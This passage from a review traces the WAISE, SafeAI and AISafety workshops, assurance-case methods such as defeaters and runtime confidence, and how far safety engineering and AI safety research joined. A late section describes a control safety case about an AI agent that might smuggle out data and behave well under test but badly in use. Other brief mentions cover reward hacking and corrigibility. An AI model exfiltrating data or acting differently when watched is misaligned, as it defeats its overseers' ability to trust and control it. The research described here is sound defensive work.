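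Bloomfield and Rushby respond by asking how well each piece of evidence would also fit the opposite claim. Neuron coverage does badly by this standard because it was high whether or not the tests were varied. They also want engineers to look for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. The engineers then have to find more evidence, restrict the claim or accept the remaining risk openly.

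The usefulness of defeaters depends on the honesty and imagination of the people who look for them. Gohar and colleagues found that engineers often document defeaters poorly, and warn that a company could game an audit and project false confidence. One proposed measure counts how many of the listed defeaters the engineers have resolved, which would reward a team for listing many easy ones. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard record of who raised each defeater, why, and what risk remains. They have tried it in two case studies, but not yet in a study with users.

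Practitioners seem to prefer such methods to numbers. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and found that the most common ways of gaining confidence were peer review, defeaters and checklists. The interviewees came from the researchers' networks, so they may not be typical. But their doubts about numerical confidence have some support. When Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples for several numerical methods, they mostly failed or got implausible results. Many of these methods start from an expert's degree of belief, whereas an uncertainty wrapper starts from counted errors, which is an advantage if the data are representative.

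Software can only partly replace human reviewers. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that review tools mostly check whether a case has the right structure and offer limited help with the evidence. Researchers have started to use language models in reviews, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) includes instructions for a model to list a case's problems and then its defeaters. However, the model may skip the search for defeaters if it finds no problems, so a case that looks flawless but rests on weak evidence could pass.

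Patterns are still central to current work. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends them to driving systems built on models that combine vision, language and action. One of the recent methods it lists is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which provides patterns and a process for producing the evidence during development.

The bigger change since the early WAISE papers is that researchers now want to keep revising the safety argument while the system is running. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires that every claim have evidence and that the evidence be valid. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from those two requirements and updates the confidence in an argument during operation. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using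 Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) links uncertainty estimates for a parking system's object detector to specific goals in the system's safety case. If confidence falls too far, the operator has a reason to restrict the vehicle. But Gohar and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring relies on triggers that someone has specified in advance.

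## How far the workshops joined safety engineering and AI safety research

The organizers of all three workshops wanted to bring safety engineers and AI safety researchers together. Safety engineers, who do most of the work on assurance cases, usually start with a particular machine and ask how it could hurt someone. AI safety researchers tend to start with the learning system and ask why it might pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. Many of them worry most about systems more capable than any that exist today.

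### What the organizers wanted

The first call for papers from WAISE, in 2018, was addressed to experts in AI, safety engineering, ethics, standardization, certification and robotics, and to industries from aerospace to agriculture. Its 29 topics ranged from safety standards to the trolley problem. They included all five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential agenda for AI safety research:

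- negative side effects, or damage that a system does on the way to its goal
- reward hacking
- scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system when they can't check all its work
- safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without making dangerous errors
- distributional shift, or conditions that differ from the training data

The founders of WAISE evidently knew the other field's agenda. The passage on moral philosophy and engineering in the 2019 introduction, published in the volume edited by Romanovsky and colleagues, comes almost word for word from the founders' call for papers. Only Theodorou, of the four people who signed that introduction, had organized the 2018 edition, so Chihani signed a text that came mostly from the earlier organizers.

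SafeAI's organizers also wanted to cover both systems built for one application and more general ones, which could bring risks that nobody anticipates. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* that people working on AI safety must "bridge the short-term with the long-term perspectives". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge helped organize the first edition. According to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), the workshops also make safety part of the wider field of AI and give researchers a place to publish good work on it.

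AISafety's first call for papers, in 2019, went furthest in covering long-term safety. The organizers asked people to consider how the safety problems of present systems connect with those of future ones, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. One topic was corrigibility, or whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2023, AISafety's organizers wrote that they wanted to treat AI and safety engineering as "a global whole".

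The 2023 call listed the same 18 topics as the 2019 call, although AI had changed a great deal in between. The organizers probably copied the list. Calls like these are good evidence of what organizers hoped for, but not of what participants discussed.

### Who took part

WAISE's steering committee, which advised the chairs, is the best-known example of people from the two fields working together. In 2018 and 2019 it included Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the risks of advanced AI, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, a safety engineer who works on self-driving cars.

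But the number of committee members concerned mainly with advanced AI fell from three of six in 2018 to one of seven in 2019. The two who left were Roman Yampolskiy, who writes about the dangers of superintelligent AI, and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. Rob Alexander, Virginia Dignum and Espinoza joined in 2019.

The wider committees overlapped a lot for workshops held with such different conferences. WAISE 2019 had 41 different people among its chairs, steering committee and reviewers, after removing a second entry for Koopman and merging two versions of Philippa Ryan Conmy's name. SafeAI had 55 organizers and reviewers in 2020. Twenty-one people were on both lists, 51% of the WAISE group and 38% of the SafeAI group.

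The overlap is weaker evidence that the fields joined, because most of the 21 were safety engineers, software engineers or verification researchers. SafeAI's list also included five people who work on the risks of advanced AI and were not on the WAISE list: Yampolskiy, Nitzberg, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Russell was on both lists, but almost no one else from that field was. The overlap therefore mostly shows that safety engineers were willing to review for a workshop at an AI conference, while far fewer AI safety researchers reviewed for WAISE.

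Two reviewers for the same workshop may also never talk to each other, whereas organizers have to agree on a program. John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, and Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin helped organize SafeAI with Mallah and Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2020, 2021 and 2022, which is better evidence of a working relationship than 21 shared names.

The three series also had founders in common. Espinoza organized the first WAISE and is listed first among the organizers of AISafety 2019 and SafeAI 2020. Castillo-Effen chaired WAISE and helped organize SafeAI. He was listed again at WAISE in 2024, when he also co-wrote the preface to AISafety. This overlap probably helps explain why the three series have such similar aims and formats.

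### Sessions and debates

SafeAI and AISafety used the same session format as WAISE, in which a discussant gave criticism before a joint debate. An engineer presenting a paper on test coverage might have to answer someone who thought other dangers mattered more. The SafeAI 2022 organizers, Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), told the audience in their opening slides, *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, that it was probably possible to "harshly criticise any paper here today", since with so many perspectives in the room, every author was likely to have missed something important. They asked people to be critical but constructive.

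This format can bring the fields together only if a session contains papers from both. The organizers grouped papers by topic, which tends to put engineers' papers in the same session.

WAISE invited both fields, but judging by the papers from 2019 and 2020, the work presented came mainly from safety engineering. The three sessions in 2019 were on the reliability of machine learning, automated driving, and uncertainty. None of the 13 titles mentions any of the five problems from the 2018 call, or aligning an AI system's values with people's, though Fang and Johnson do discuss reward hacking in their paper. The nearest thing to moral philosophy was a poster on the Moral Machine, a well-known online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save. The 2020 papers covered much the same subjects, including safety case patterns, neuron coverage and uncertainty wrappers.

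SafeAI 2021 had a broader program. The second session included a paper on test coverage by Rob Ashmore and Alec Banks, both WAISE reviewers in 2019. The fourth session, on autonomous agents, included a paper on agents that can modify themselves and another on impact regularizers, which are meant to prevent side effects by penalizing an agent for changing its surroundings too much. The discussant for either session did not have to compare its papers with those in the other, although people could do so in the general debate.

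The second session did bring different approaches together. It included the coverage paper, a paper on assessing automated driving, and one on the safety properties of inductive logic programming, a way of learning rules that people can read. A discussant had to give useful comments on all three.

The separation was easier to see in 2023. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists two panels with no speakers in common. Russell, Nitzberg and Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher in Beijing, discussed AGI and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Speakers from Thales, CEA and the car-parts maker Valeo discussed Confiance.ai, the French program behind the trustworthiness scores that Chihani helped to describe. If Russell and the engineer from Valeo had been on the same panel, they could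 have discussed whether an assurance case is any use for a system whose goals nobody fully understands.

The invited talks and panels show how the balance differed between workshops:

| Edition | Engineering and industry | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2019 | Assured autonomy (DARPA) | Ethically bounded AI; adversarial robustness; analysis of neural agents |
| WAISE 2019 | Keynote by Mario Trapp, an embedded systems researcher | None |
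| SafeAI 2021 | Tools for trusted AI (Thales and Renault) | Avoiding negative side effects |
| SafeAI 2023 | Confiance.ai panel; driverless trains (Siemens) | AGI and alignment panel; cooperative AI |
| AISafety 2024 | Aviation certification; Confiance.ai | None |

The table leaves out a policy talk from AISafety 2024 and the keynote from SafeAI 2021, which the organizers had not settled when they published their preface. SafeAI's organizers invited speakers from both safety engineering and AI safety research every time, whereas the WAISE and AISafety editions in the table leaned toward engineering.

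AISafety 2024, in Jeju, South Korea, was the smallest of these editions, with 11 submissions and eight accepted papers. In *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*, Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) still promise in the preface to connect the short term with the long term, in the same words as the 2021 SafeAI preface. They also announce a focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, but none of the eight titles mentions reinforcement learning, AGI or alignment. Three of the papers were about keeping models reliable despite attackers, wrongly labelled data or hardware errors. One was about detecting unusual inputs to language models, and another was about recognizing AI-generated writing. The other three dealt with assessing the safety of deep learning systems, combining several models in an autonomous vehicle, and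 keeping data private. By then the workshop had a session on generative AI, but little on the long-term questions that its founders had raised in 2019.

### Joint papers and citations

Even a workshop with separate sessions can lead people to work together afterwards, which should eventually produce papers with authors from both fields. Judging by the authors' names, neither the 2021 nor the 2023 SafeAI program has a paper that pairs the safety engineers at York with researchers at Berkeley or CSER. Each group presented its own work. For example, at SafeAI 2023 Russell and three colleagues had a paper on learning a reward from several teachers, and Habli and three colleagues had one on transferring assurance for autonomous systems.

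Methods crossed between the two fields, although researchers from each rarely wrote papers together. Two papers at SafeAI 2023 applied safety assurance to reinforcement learning agents, using estimates of the agents' uncertainty. Simon Burton, who had presented confidence arguments for pedestrian detection at WAISE 2019, co-wrote one of them. These agents are a central subject of AI safety research because problems such as reward hacking arise from the way they learn. The two papers are probably the best evidence in the programs that the fields were joining and not just appearing at the same workshops. Other WAISE authors took their existing work to SafeAI. Nadjm-Tehrani, for example, co-wrote a SafeAI 2023 paper that again verified tree ensembles, this time against geometric changes to the input.

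Citations would be a stricter test, because an author can attend a debate without using any of it. Fang and Johnson cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in their WAISE 2019 paper, so at least one engineering paper drew directly on the AI safety research agenda. One citation isn't enough to show how common this was, and *Concrete Problems* was so widely read that they could have found it without a workshop.

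### Safety cases for the most capable models

AI safety researchers have since adopted one of safety engineering's main tools, the safety case, and now write them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out data. A red team attacks the safeguards by building versions of the agent that deliberately try to do this in a test environment. The developers must then show that the red team drew out the agent's full ability to smuggle out data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that they extrapolated cautiously from the test results.

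Burton and colleagues had raised much the same questions about pedestrian detectors in 2019, asking whether a test sample was representative and whether its results extended to other inputs. But a capable agent, unlike a pedestrian detector, might have a reason to behave well during a test and badly in use, so the red team has to act as a hostile agent.

Safety engineers were writing safety cases long before WAISE, and AI safety researchers could have learned the method from many other places, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the workshops influenced this work. Only citations of the workshop papers or an account from the researchers could establish influence.

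The link through people is firmer. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes one approach for both narrow systems and those built on frontier models. Ibrahim Habli and Richard Hawkins had worked with Burton on the WAISE 2019 paper, and McDermid, another co-author of the 2025 paper, had helped to organize SafeAI. So some people who had discussed cars at these workshops were writing about frontier models a few years later. They might well have done so without the workshops, since they had worked on safety cases for years.

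### Which series continued

Of the three workshops, only WAISE clearly still ran in 2025 and 2026. Its eighth edition was in Stockholm, and SAFECOMP scheduled the ninth for 22 September 2026 in Valencia. WAISE was no longer the only workshop there with AI in its title, because SAFECOMP had added one on dependable AI in embedded systems and another on people relying too much on AI in safety-critical work.

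AISafety seems to have stopped after 2024. It is not in IJCAI's workshop lists for 2025 or 2026, although one workshop number is missing from the 2026 list. The 2026 list does include new workshops on safe physical AI and on a roadmap for trustworthy AI agents, along with the second edition of one on the safety of AI-generated content. Specialized workshops like these may attract more papers than a general one, but they make it less likely that a certification engineer and an alignment researcher will attend the same session.

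SafeAI has no known AAAI edition after 2023. Its website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still advertises the 2023 edition. AAAI's 2024 workshop list doesn't include SafeAI, but the list skips a few numbers, so a 2024 edition can't be ruled out. SafeAI probably didn't stop for lack of papers, since submissions rose from 44 in 2021 to 48 in 2023. A lack of papers is a more plausible explanation for AISafety, which received 11 submissions in 2024.

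A workshop called SafeAI also took place in 2025, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in Rio de Janeiro. It probably shares only its name with the AAAI series. Its call doesn't mention AAAI or the five earlier SafeAI workshops, which the organizers would have had good reason to advertise if they were continuing the series. It also lists different topics, including federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data, and the hijacking of AI agents. The organizers planned no formal proceedings, whereas the AAAI series had published its papers every year.
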